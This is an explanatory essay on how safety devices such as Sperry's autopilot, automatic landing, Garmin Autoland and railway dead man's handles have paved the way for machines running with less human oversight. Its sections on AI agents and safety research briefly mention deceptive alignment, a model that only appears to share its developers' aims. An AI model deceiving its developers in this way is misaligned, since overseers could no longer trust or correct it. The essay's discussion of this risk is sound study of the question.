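# When safety features turn into stepping stones toward autonomy

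## What it means for a safety feature to lead to autonomy

The first public flight under an autopilot took place in Paris in 1914, at a competition for aeroplane safety. *Celebrating 100 Years of Autopilot*, a US government page from ESC, describes how the pilot, Lawrence Sperry, flew past the crowd with his hands in the air. The device was meant to keep an aeroplane steady, but the flight showed that it could also keep the aeroplane flying without anyone holding the controls.

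Similar sequences occur with trains, car brakes, cameras that watch drivers, and the training and testing of AI models. Engineers, firms or regulators introduce something to prevent accidents, and later the machine runs with less human control than before. Each case raises two separate questions: whether the safety feature caused the extra autonomy or only came first, and whether the result was safer, counting the harm from the added use as well as the harm avoided. A feature that causes a great deal of autonomy may still save lives on balance, and when autonomy makes things worse, it may have had some other cause.

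### Terms

A safety feature is a device, training method or rule that people introduce mainly on the grounds that it reduces harm. Smoke alarms and speed limits are examples. Because the definition depends on the argument made at the time, it includes features that failed to reduce harm but not conveniences that happened to save lives.

Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person deciding or checking. It is separate from capability. A washing machine is not clever, but it has a fair amount of autonomy because it runs for an hour or more while the household is out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies this distinction to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement,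 and treats this as a choice that developers make. A very capable agent that must get approval before every action has low autonomy, while a program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates them with a single agent, keeping the model, tools and computer the same and varying only how much the user has to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, concludes that capability tests alone cannot measure autonomy.

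Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. If a second model had to approve an agent's every step, the agent would rank low on their scale. By the definition above, its autonomy would be high, because no person would be deciding or checking anything. This difference matters wherever an automatic check replaces a human one.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or hours flown. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) treats it as one ingredient of risk, alongside hazard and vulnerability. In the paper's example, a driver can reduce the risk of a crash by driving slower (less hazard), choosing less dangerous roads (less exposure) or wearing a seat belt (less vulnerability). Many safety features, like the seat belt, do nothing to limit exposure, so it can still grow.

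A safety feature has a dual effect when it lowers the harm per unit of use and also makes more use, or more autonomous use, possible. Street lighting makes each walk home safer and brings more people out after dark. The miners' safety lamp is an older example. Coal mines contained firedamp, mostly methane, which a naked flame could set off. The lamp that Humphry Davy developed in 1815 enclosed the flame in wire gauze, which let air in but kept the flame from spreading to the gas outside. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), John Buddle, who valued collieries on the river Tyne, agreed before a House of Lords committee that the lamp had much reduced explosions. But he said that on average over 34 years, in scarcely half of which miners had had the lamp, "the loss of life has been nearly about the same". He attributed this to the opening of more dangerous mines that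 nobody could have worked without the lamp.

Deaths per ton give a more favorable picture. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015), a lecture by a historian of science, reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east of England fell after 1815 as steeply as they had risen before. Both accounts can be true if fewer miners died per ton but the mines produced many more tons. Deaths per ton can also overstate gains in safety, because the figure falls when a miner digs more coal in a day, even if his day is as dangerous as ever. The lamp made no machine autonomous, but the same counting problem arises when machines run unattended for more hours.

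Risk compensation means that people take more risk because they feel, or are, better protected. For example, a skier buys a helmet and tries a steeper slope. In 1852, a parliamentary committee concluded that relying too much on the safety lamp had led mines to neglect ventilation, which was the better protection against firedamp. The extra risk is usually small compared with the protection, but it can cancel part of the gain and occasionally all of it.

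The last term is the baseline, which is what would have happened without the feature. Someone who takes a cold remedy and recovers in a week has learned little about the remedy, because most colds clear up in about that time. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same reasoning to AI safety research, which they think should improve safety more than it would have improved "by default". Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to detect inputs unlike those a model has processed before. Image classifiers that are generally more accurate also tend to be better at this. So if a new method raises accuracy and improves anomaly detection only as much as usually accompanies that gain, it has made the model no safer than ordinary progress would have.

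### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued a standard scale of autonomy for cars in 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The table combines that edition's names for the levels with the plainer descriptions in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart from PAVE, a public education campaign. Adaptive cruise control, listed in the table, adjusts the car's speed to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead.

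| Level | SAE's name | What the person must do | What the feature does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive | Warns, or helps for a moment | Blind-spot warning, automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive and supervise constantly | Steers, or controls speed | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Drive and supervise constantly | Steers and controls speed | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
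| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Take over when the feature requests it | Drives under limited conditions | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing while the feature is on | Drives under limited conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing while the feature is on | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | As Level 4, without the limits |

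The steps between levels are not equal. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), an early summary of the standard, singles out the line between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2 the person is driving, even when both feet are off the pedals and the car is steering itself. From Level 3 the car is driving, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over. Products don't have to reach the market in the order of the levels, so a firm can build a Level 4 taxi without ever having sold a Level 2 car.

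An SAE level describes the role that a car's design gives the driver, whatever the driver actually does. SAE International gives the example of a person who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A Level 2 car can therefore travel long stretches with nobody watching the road, a kind of autonomy that its official level doesn't reflect.

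SAE International's definition of driving automation also excludes automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid. Both intervene only briefly, so neither changes the driver's role. (PAVE's chart puts emergency braking at Level 0, which is nearly equivalent.) By this definition, some of the best-known safety features in cars add no driving automation, and if they led to any, they did so indirectly.

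### Four routes from safety to autonomy

A safety feature can lead to autonomy indirectly through reuse, the replacement of a human check, permission or a change in people's behaviour. One feature may work in several of these ways at once, but each leaves a different kind of evidence.

Reuse is the most tangible way a safety feature can lead to autonomy. Engineers develop a part, a data set or a method for safety, and an autonomous machine turns out to need it too. SAE International notes that a driving automation system may in practice share hardware and software, such as a processor or operating code, with other systems in the vehicle. In AI, developers more often reuse a method. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) concerns reward modelling, in which developers train one model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its scores to train another. The paper gives safety as its motive,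 but grants that better reward models may also make AI systems more capable and reduce the expertise needed to train them. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects "capabilities externalities". They explain that these are hard to avoid because users prefer smarter models, so training a model towards what users prefer can make it smarter.

A more capable system becomes more autonomous only when somebody decides to let it run for longer or with less supervision. A component shared by a safety feature and an autonomous system therefore shows only that the feature made autonomy easier to build. To show that the feature led to autonomy, one also needs to know who decided to give the system more autonomy and whether they would have done so without the component.

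Sometimes a safety feature does the job of a person who used to keep watch. An electric kettle that switches itself off at the boil prevents fires, and the same switch means that nobody has to watch the kettle. Similarly, in Feng and colleagues' example of a single agent at five levels, the model and tools stay fixed, and autonomy rises as soon as the user no longer has to approve each step. In such cases the feature leads directly to autonomy, but its effect on safety is less certain, because the automatic check may catch less than the person did, or different things. A kettle switch that detects boiling water can't detect a child reaching for the handle.

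Permission comes from a regulator, an employer or a firm's own management, which allows more activity or less supervision because of the feature. *Systems Thinking for Safety*, which deals with air traffic control, says directly that where heavier traffic could endanger safety, safety must improve before capacity can increase. The mine owners followed the same reasoning when they reopened old collieries once they had the lamp. In slides on safety and automation, Hollnagel (2018) repeats a general version that he credits to Lawrence Hirschhorn, the "law of stretched systems", according to which every system is stretched to its full capacity and any improvement, whatever the reason for it, is used to make activity faster and more intense.

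The claim that safety features lead to more of the activity they make safer is too strong as a law. Smoke alarms have presumably not led households to light more fires. The claim fits best where someone profits from more activity and risk is what holds them back, as in mining and aviation. Permission is easier to investigate in one respect, because it tends to leave documents. For example, if a rule allows hands-free driving only in cars with a certain camera, that condition is written in the rule.

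The last way a safety feature can lead to autonomy is through risk compensation, in which people take less care because they feel safer. A driver who trusts the car looks away for longer, so the car has more autonomy in practice than its makers or regulators granted it, even though no rule has changed and no part has moved from one machine to another. Developers may respond to safety features in the same way. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents methods for reading and steering what goes on inside an AI model. In answer to a question about how the work could hasten danger, the paper says that people may worry less about deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims), and that this may encourage companies or countries to race harder.

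That answer is a conjecture, since nobody observed the effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a similar objection, that safety work creates a false sense of security and so leads companies to release AI models sooner. They replied in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, though the field should be on guard later. Feelings of safety are harder to document than permits or shared parts, so a claim of this kind needs measurements of behaviour, ideally of the same people with and without the feature.

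### What would count against a causal link

A plausible route from a safety feature to autonomy does not show that the feature led to it, because autonomy can follow for other reasons and may have been coming anyway. James considers it almost certain that Davy and the engineer George Stephenson invented their safety lamps independently, within months of each other. Without Davy's lamp, Stephenson's would probably have opened the deep seams, which is a good reason not to credit the result to Davy's lamp in particular. There is still no reason to doubt that safety lamps as a class opened the seams, and Buddle testified that the only alternative to a naked flame, a device called the steel mill, could itself cause explosions. The verdict therefore depends on how broadly one describes the feature. If a feature only brought autonomy forward by five years, it is responsible for the accidents and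 benefits of those five years, but not for everything afterwards.

A second kind of counter-evidence is a case in which someone reached the same autonomy without the feature. One such case is enough to show that the feature was not necessary. The feature may still have helped those who had it, by making autonomy cheaper or quicker to reach, or by persuading a regulator who would otherwise have refused. The comparison is most informative when the two parties had similar funding, technology and laws, but they seldom do.

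The feature may also never have been mainly about safety. On a timeline headed "Five Eras of Safety", the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists cruise control beside seat belts and antilock brakes as "Safety/Convenience Features". For the years from 2016 it lists adaptive cruise control and traffic jam assist as "Partially Automated Safety Features". But cruise control spares the driver's right foot, while a seat belt is useful only in a crash. If a product began as a convenience and was labelled a safety feature later, its growth into autonomy is weak evidence of where safety features lead. AI research has the same difficulty with labels. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that researchers may have an incentive to present their work as safety to appeal to grantmakers, even when the advance is mostly in capability. A safety label alone doesn't prove what a feature was for. Better evidence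 is what its makers, buyers and regulators wrote when it was new, before anyone knew what it would make possible.

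## The aircraft autopilot, from a safety prize to flight with fewer pilots

### How Sperry's stabilizer worked

A gust could tip an early aeroplane out of level flight, so the pilot had to keep making corrections by hand until landing. Lawrence Sperry built a machine to make those corrections, as William Scheck describes in a biographical article on HistoryNet.

A gyroscope is a fast-spinning wheel mounted so that it keeps pointing the same way when the frame around it tilts. Sperry's device had four, each turning at 7,000 revolutions a minute and powered by a small windmill generator on the upper wing. When a wing dropped, the airframe tilted relative to the gyroscopes, and this movement opened valves that let compressed air drive pistons. The pistons pulled levers that moved the control surfaces, the hinged panels with which a pilot steers. As the wing rose back into position, the controls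 returned to neutral. An airspeed gauge triggered a further correction if the aeroplane flew so slowly that it might lose lift. The whole apparatus weighed 40 pounds.

Engineers call this negative feedback, because the device measures an error and acts against it. In its simplest form the rule is

u = −kθ

where θ is the angle of tilt, u is how far the control surface moves, and k is how strongly the device responds. If k is too small the aeroplane recovers sluggishly, and if it is too large the aeroplane swings past level and has to come back. A slow response also causes overshooting, which troubled the Sperry autopilot on American bombers of the late 1930s. Its successor also measured how quickly the angle was changing, so it could respond sooner. None of these devices could detect a hill or another aircraft.

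During trials in California, the US Navy assigned a lieutenant, Patrick Bellinger, to fly with Sperry. Bellinger tended to grab the controls whenever the gyroscopes seemed slow. On one flight he restrained himself and waited too long, and the aeroplane flew into the water. Both men were soaked but otherwise unharmed. Like Bellinger, people who supervise automatic machines still struggle to tell a device that is about to correct itself from one that has failed.

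In Paris on 18 June 1914, 57 aeroplanes with various safety improvements competed, and Sperry's was the only one with a gyroscopic stabilizer. After the pass with his hands in the air, he flew another in which his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed about seven feet out along the wing. The aeroplane banked under Cachin's weight and the stabilizer levelled it. Then both men climbed out, one on each wing, and flew past the judges with nobody in the pilot's seat. They won 50,000 francs, about $10,000. Cachin's walk was relevant to safety because it showed the device correcting a disturbance, while the empty seat demonstrated autonomy. Scheck adds that the device later took off and landed unassisted with a French officer aboard, which is hard to reconcile with its having no way to measure its height.

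### The flying bomb

Three years later the same technology was flying aeroplanes that had no pilot's seat. But the idea of the pilotless aeroplane was older than the prize. In 1911 Lawrence's father, Elmer Sperry, who made gyroscopes for ships, became interested in controlling aeroplanes by radio. He realized that this would work only if the aeroplane could keep itself steady, so he began adapting his naval equipment. The US Navy paid for the research and provided a flying boat for tests in 1913, and the French War Department was one of the two sponsors of the Paris competition.

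After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Navy agreed to fund a flying bomb that Elmer Sperry had been developing with fellow inventor Peter Cooper Hewitt. It supplied seven seaplanes and bought six sets of Sperry's control gear. The engineers supplemented the stabilizer with a gyroscope that held the heading, a barometer that held the height and a mechanism that measured the distance flown. The aircraft would drop its bombs or dive after flying a preset distance. In tests that autumn, with a pilot aboard to handle the take-off, the gear flew a seaplane 30 miles and released a bag of sand within two miles of the target.

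Flights with nobody aboard went worse. Curtiss, an aircraft manufacturer, built six light machines without seats or ordinary controls, and most launch attempts ended in crashes. On 6 March 1918, one took off from the roof of a moving car and flew 1,000 yards as planned. It was the first controlled flight by an unmanned heavier-than-air aircraft, and the team could not repeat it. On 17 October they launched an empty seaplane from a catapult. The stabilizer worked, and the aircraft climbed steadily and held its course to within two degrees. But the distance gear, set for eight miles, failed, and there was no pilot aboard to compensate. Observers last saw the aircraft at about 4,000 feet, heading east.

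When the war ended a few weeks later, the Navy had not put the weapon into production. The flying bomb is a very direct case of reuse, since it could not have flown without the stabilizer. It is weaker evidence that the pursuit of safety led to the bomb, because Elmer Sperry had remote control in mind three years before the prize and his main backer was a navy. Without the 1914 safety competition, the flying bomb would probably still have appeared at about the same time.

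### Fatigue, fog and the flight engineer

On a long flight, an autopilot's main benefit is that it lets the pilot rest. In 1931 the American pilot Wiley Post flew around the world in 8 days, 15 hours and 51 minutes with a navigator, Harold Gatty, who also served as copilot. Two years later Post did it alone in 7 days, 18 hours and 49 minutes, with a Sperry autopilot and a radio direction finder in place of Gatty. Post had some trouble with the autopilot but still finished 21 hours faster. One record attempt can't show how much either instrument contributed, but it is an early example of a device for relieving a tired pilot that also helped replace a crew member.

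Automatic landing came out of British research that began at the end of the Second World War. Radio beams guided the aeroplane down towards the runway, and a radio altimeter measured its height over the last few feet so that the autopilot could raise the nose at the right moment. British regulators required that the system cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. The Trident airliner met the requirement with three parallel control channels, so that if one failed the other two could outvote it. A Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger service in June 1965. Permission to land in thicker fog came in stages, as evidence built up from landings in better weather.

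Whether automatic landing made flying safer depends on the alternative. It was much safer than having a pilot land by hand in fog. But a careful airline would have sent the flight to a clear airport or cancelled it, and compared with that, automatic landing mostly improved punctuality while adding a small risk. It is a clear case of a dual effect. The crew stayed in the cockpit, however, and had to watch the approach and be ready to abandon it.

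The flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electrical supply and cabin pressure, did leave the cockpit, but the autopilot had little to do with this. Other automation took over the engineer's tasks, and screens showed the pilots only what needed attention. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 had flown with two pilots since the 1960s. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a larger version, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two in 1980, the main American pilots' union objected and threatened to stop work. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, led by former FAA head John McLucas, to settle the dispute.

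The task force reported in July 1981. It found that the FAA had been right about the DC-9-80, and that two pilots could also safely fly the coming generation of airliners, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. It concluded that a third crew member was not justified on safety grounds, partly because two-pilot jets had an accident record no worse than that of three-pilot jets. The union accepted the result, and Boeing converted 767s that it had already begun to build for crews of three.

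Airliners designed for two pilots have since had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the three-crew jets they replaced. The newer aircraft also had better engines and warning systems, and their crews were better trained, so this record does not prove that the flight engineer was useless. But it does show that removing a crew member need not cancel the gains from other improvements. Two pilots could not have managed a large jet's systems without automation.

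### One pilot in small aircraft

Regulators have gone further with smaller aeroplanes, where the rules explicitly tie single-pilot flight to the autopilot. European law requires two pilots on commercial flights in aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. In some smaller aeroplanes, a single pilot may fly by instruments, but only with an autopilot that can hold height and heading (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). The manual for the Honda HA-420, a small business jet, likewise requires a working autopilot for single-pilot flight. The lone pilot also needs particular training and experience.

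An autopilot of this kind can fly the aeroplane while its pilot reads a chart, but it can't take over if the pilot collapses. Rutten and colleagues cite US accident data for 1980 to 1989 that include 51 cases of a pilot becoming incapacitated on a scheduled airline flight, and in each case the other pilot recovered the aircraft. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, and every death was on a flight with one pilot. Without the number of flights of each kind, these figures don't give a risk per hour, but they are a fair measure of how much a second pilot helps when the first is incapacitated. Regulators tolerate the risk in small aeroplanes partly because fewer people are aboard.

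Regulators can also change their minds. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation 500-series jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number of affected aircraft at about 1,250. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), from the German aviation site aero.de, links the decision to widespread breaches of the operating conditions and to fatal accidents.

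### The European study of one pilot in the cruise

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that pilots can take turns sleeping. Travel Tomorrow reported that between 2019 and 2022 the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to approve a different arrangement, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one could leave to rest while the other flew alone. Airbus argued that its new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better.

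EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres and an Italian consultancy. The resulting *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how aircraft manufacturers present existing automation as a stepping stone to greater autonomy. They argue that cockpits are already so automated that one pilot can handle long stretches of cruise while the other sleeps. With advanced systems, new procedures and training, they say, this arrangement becomes a basis for "more autonomous operations", which could eventually mean one pilot for the whole flight.

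The researchers asked whether the arrangement would be as safe as flying with two pilots. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator experiments. One set, in an Airbus A320 simulator, covered fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. The other, in an A350 simulator, tested lone pilots during routine flying and system failures.

Current rules already let a pilot nap in the seat during the cruise for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up, so flying with one alert pilot is not entirely new. But the solo segments manufacturers have in mind last 120 to 150 minutes, and the resting pilot would be away from the cockpit. In the A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep at the controls. The arrangement gives the resting pilot more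 sleep but may leave the only person on duty bored and drowsy.

Waking the other pilot is a slow way to get help. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes after sleep. The study's own experiment found no such effect on crews' performance, even when they had to deal with an engine fire after a solo segment was cut short. That result offers limited reassurance, because few pilots took part and the resting pilot was already awake and had been back in the cockpit for less than three minutes when the fire began. Most participants in the other experiment found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period. Some pointed out that a captain would not sit idle through an emergency just to complete it.

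Some emergencies leave almost no time to respond. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask, and Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible.

A lone pilot might also fall ill without anybody noticing. In a 1971 simulation in which one pilot feigned subtle incapacitation, the other took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. The researchers held that an automatic detector would have to match that average, and no equipment they examined was as accurate as a human colleague. Cameras may fail in poor light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Software that checks for odd control inputs is little use during cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods.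 Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, but that is much slower than 90 seconds, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

How much this matters depends on what counts as incapacitation. The companion report puts medical incapacitation in flight at no more than 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. Pilots who answered the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, so the answers probably include much ordinary tiredness, and the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a second pilot usually helps by noticing when a tired colleague is performing worse, which is also the condition that is hardest for detectors to recognise.

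Pilots also check each other's decisions. In the A350 simulator, a lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to. The error stood until the second pilot came back and they went through the decision together. A computer can check predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has entered a height correctly, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace the cross-check in general. The proposal differs most in this respect from the removal of the flight engineer, which still left a second person to catch a pilot's mistake.

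A second pilot does not guarantee that errors will be caught either. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected while two copilots were at the controls and the captain was on a rest break. He returned about a minute and a half later but did not work out what was wrong before the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after that, killing all 228 people aboard. The accident also shows how little a rested colleague may be able to do when joining an emergency partway through.

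Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that were supposed to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not test whether those systems would work. They also had no accident rate to measure for one-pilot cruise, since no airline flies that way. But the manufacturers want to change an arrangement with a very good record, so it is reasonable to expect them to prove that the new one is as safe.

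The researchers expected the number of flights and their routes to stay the same, so exposure would not increase, and total risk would rise only if each flight became less safe. They also expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on working hours, which is odd for a proposal meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights.

### EASA's timetable and the dispute over the second pilot

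In January 2025, before the study appeared, EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. On its page about the study, EASA accepts the finding and says that its rulemaking will concentrate on what it calls a smart cockpit, which has equipment that reduces the pilots' workload and monitors their alertness. Airlines would first use this equipment with two pilots aboard, and EASA would consider new ways of operating only if the equipment proved its safety benefit there.

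The plan is cautious, and it is an unusually open example of safety features leading to autonomy, since EASA has announced the steps in advance. An alertness monitor, much like the cameras that watch car drivers, would first be installed to protect flights with two pilots. If it worked, its record would become evidence for flying with one. But a monitor that makes two pilots safer may still not be able to replace one of them. Data from two-pilot flights would show how often it catches a drowsy pilot, and much less about what happens when it misses one who is flying alone.

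Pilots' unions reject the idea outright. In August 2025 the international federations of airline pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) submitted a paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, to the assembly of the UN's aviation agency. They argued that one-pilot cruise solves no existing safety problem, that its motive is to cut labour costs, and that it would raise costs instead. They said automation should be a resource for crews, not a replacement for them. They also said that new pilots learn much of the job by flying beside experienced ones and would have less chance to do so, an effect the simulators could not test.

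The pilots' federation's paper cites the EASA study but goes further than its evidence. The researchers found that nobody could yet show that flying with fewer pilots was equally safe, whereas the federation called the risks "beyond tolerable levels". In December 2026 the transport workers' federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots in every passenger cockpit. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the flight attendants' leader Sara Nelson said, "One pilot means no backup."

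Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so pointing to either side's interests doesn't settle the matter. Pilots were wrong in 1981 when they said two-person crews would be dangerous, but the task force that year could examine years of flights by two-pilot jets. No comparable record exists for airliners with one pilot during cruise, and the record of single-pilot flights in small aircraft is not encouraging.

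### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland, made by the American avionics company Garmin and first certified in May 2020, is designed to save a small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed, which older autopilots could not do. It takes complete control, picks an airport, flies there, announces itself by radio, lowers the landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October 2026 that only one activation in a real emergency had been recorded.

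On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air without passengers from Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet. Both put on oxygen masks. The emergency systems engaged automatically, as designed, and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Neither pilot had collapsed, and they could have taken back control, but they left the system on and watched it land the aircraft safely.

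In a statement quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, explained why the pilots left the system in control. The aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and the pilots did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not use the system for one task and do the rest themselves. They preferred not to add further complications, and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

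By that account, the pilots made a sensible choice. They also extended the system's role, solely because they trusted it. Garmin had designed Autoland for an aircraft with no working pilot, where the alternative is usually a crash. Here the alternative was a landing by two trained pilots in oxygen masks, so the safety gain was smaller and harder to establish.

Because of this mismatch, Autoland's automatic radio messages incorrectly announced "pilot incapacitation", and the control tower closed the airport to other traffic. In an emergency, it is better to clear a runway needlessly than to fail to clear it, but a controller who believes the pilots are unconscious may not expect them to take back control.

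The company that had installed the system said the landing showed such autonomy to be "operational and proven", but one landing can't show that. If Autoland worked in only half of real emergencies, the first would still have an even chance of going well. Garmin's certification tests are better evidence of reliability, though they can't show how pilots will use the system when they are free to switch it off.

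The FAA said it was investigating, and AvBrief's headline, *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, reported that the NTSB, the independent US accident investigator, was too. Without findings from either agency, only the employer's statement supports the explanation for the pilots' decision.

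## Railway safety devices and trains without drivers

### The dead man's handle

Unlike an aircraft, which has to be landed, a train only has to stop if its driver collapses, and the dead man's handle makes it stop. Newman (2010) described in the New York Times how a New York subway driver presses down on a short metal arm, swivels it to start the train, and holds on. If the driver lets go for any reason, the emergency brakes come on. The city's subway trains have always had this feature.

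A dead man's pedal or handle detects only whether something is pressing on it. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, in New South Wales, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal down. The train left the rails at high speed on a curve, killing him and six other people. A driver who is awake but looking the wrong way can also keep the handle down, a problem carmakers have since tried to solve with cameras.

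The dead man's handle weakened one argument for a second person in the cab, that somebody had to stop the train if the driver collapsed. The Birney streetcar, an American tram of the 1910s fitted with the handle, was among the first public vehicles designed for a crew of one. On American railways, the move to one person in the cab led to a dispute that lasted more than thirty years.

A steam locomotive carried an engineer to drive and a fireman to feed the fire, but a diesel has no fire to feed. Time magazine reported that when the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad acquired seven diesels in the mid-1930s, it hired one engineer for each and installed a dead man's control to replace the second man. A 1927 agreement required two men in every ordinary locomotive but did not cover the diesels.

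The firemen's union fought this and won. The Burlington agreed in December 1935 to employ firemen on its diesels, and in 1937 the railways accepted the same rule nationally for all but the lightest diesels. Presidential Emergency Board No. 70's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949) recounts these agreements. It adds that some early diesels had covered considerable distances with a lone engineer in the cab and mechanics in the engine room, and that their safety record was satisfactory. The railways were therefore bound by contract to keep a second man aboard, even though they had the device and some evidence that a lone engineer in the cab was safe.

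The fireman's contribution to safety is hard to measure. In 1949 the union, which wanted a second fireman on diesels, submitted official reports of 96 collisions, derailments and similar accidents. The fireman had been in the cab in 77 of them, or 80%. The union estimated that firemen spent about 70% of running time in the cab and the rest in the engine room, so accidents were apparently no rarer when the fireman was in the cab. This comparison is crude, because the rules kept firemen in the cab on the fastest passenger trains and nobody recorded the accidents that firemen prevented.

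In 1962 a presidential commission recommended gradually removing more than 40,000 firemen from freight and yard locomotives, as Time's *Railroads* reported. Congress imposed arbitration the next year to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let the railways drop most of these firemen. They allowed the engineer of a yard locomotive, which sorts wagons, to work alone only if the locomotive had a dead man's control "in good operating condition", as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969).

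The case concerned Galveston Wharves, a small terminal railway with five yard crews. The railway ordered the controls early in 1965 and, after delays, finished installing them in December 1966. On 3 January 1967 it announced that it would abolish four firemen's jobs the next day, and the court allowed it to.

In the yards, the handle was a written condition for leaving one person alone in the cab. The railways wanted this because diesels had no fire to feed, not because of the handle, and they estimated that cutting firemen's jobs saved them more than a billion dollars in six years. On freight trains between yards, the arbitrators relied instead on the head brakeman, who usually rode in the cab.

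The railways eliminated 18,000 firemen's jobs under the award. The union later presented statistics linking the cuts to a rise in accidents, which the railways disputed. The *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 177* (1970) concluded that the evidence did not justify bringing the firemen back.

### How automatic train protection works

A dead man's handle does not help when a healthy driver misses a red signal or takes a curve too fast. Automatic train protection covers these errors. Equipment in or beside the track sends the train the highest speed permitted at that point, which is lower, or zero, if another train is ahead. A device on board measures the train's speed and applies the brakes if it exceeds this limit, whatever the driver is doing. In continuous systems, the device also brakes if the signal from the track disappears. Engineers call this design "fail-safe" because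 a broken wire stops the train instead of leaving it unprotected.

In 1922, the US railway regulator ordered 49 railways to install early versions of automatic train control. *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* describes the extension of the order to 45 more. All of those trains kept their drivers, but the equipment let railways run them faster. By the late 1940s, the regulator set maximum speeds according to the signalling and train control on each line. Several railways asked for permission to exceed 80 miles an hour without installing more of the equipment, so the limits evidently mattered to them.

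### The Victoria line and the separation of safety from driving

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves from one station to the next. London Transport had tested the method in passenger service on another line since April 1964. Smith (1966) explained to fellow signal engineers in *Victoria Line Signalling Principles* that each train had two systems, one for safety and one for driving.

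The safety system picked up pulses of current from the running rails. A rate of 420 pulses a minute permitted full speed. At 270 the train could travel at up to 22 miles an hour, and at 180 it was held to the same speed with its motors off. The emergency brakes came on if the train received no pulses or exceeded its limit, although the 22 mph limit was enforced at 25 to allow for small errors.

The driving system responded to short stretches of rail called command spots, each carrying a tone. One tone made the train coast, and another made it stop at a red signal. On the approach to a station, the tone's frequency indicated the speed the train should have reached by that point, at 100 hertz for each mile an hour. The train braked harder if it was going faster than that and eased its brakes if it was going slower. Smith expected trains to stop within five feet of the intended stopping point.

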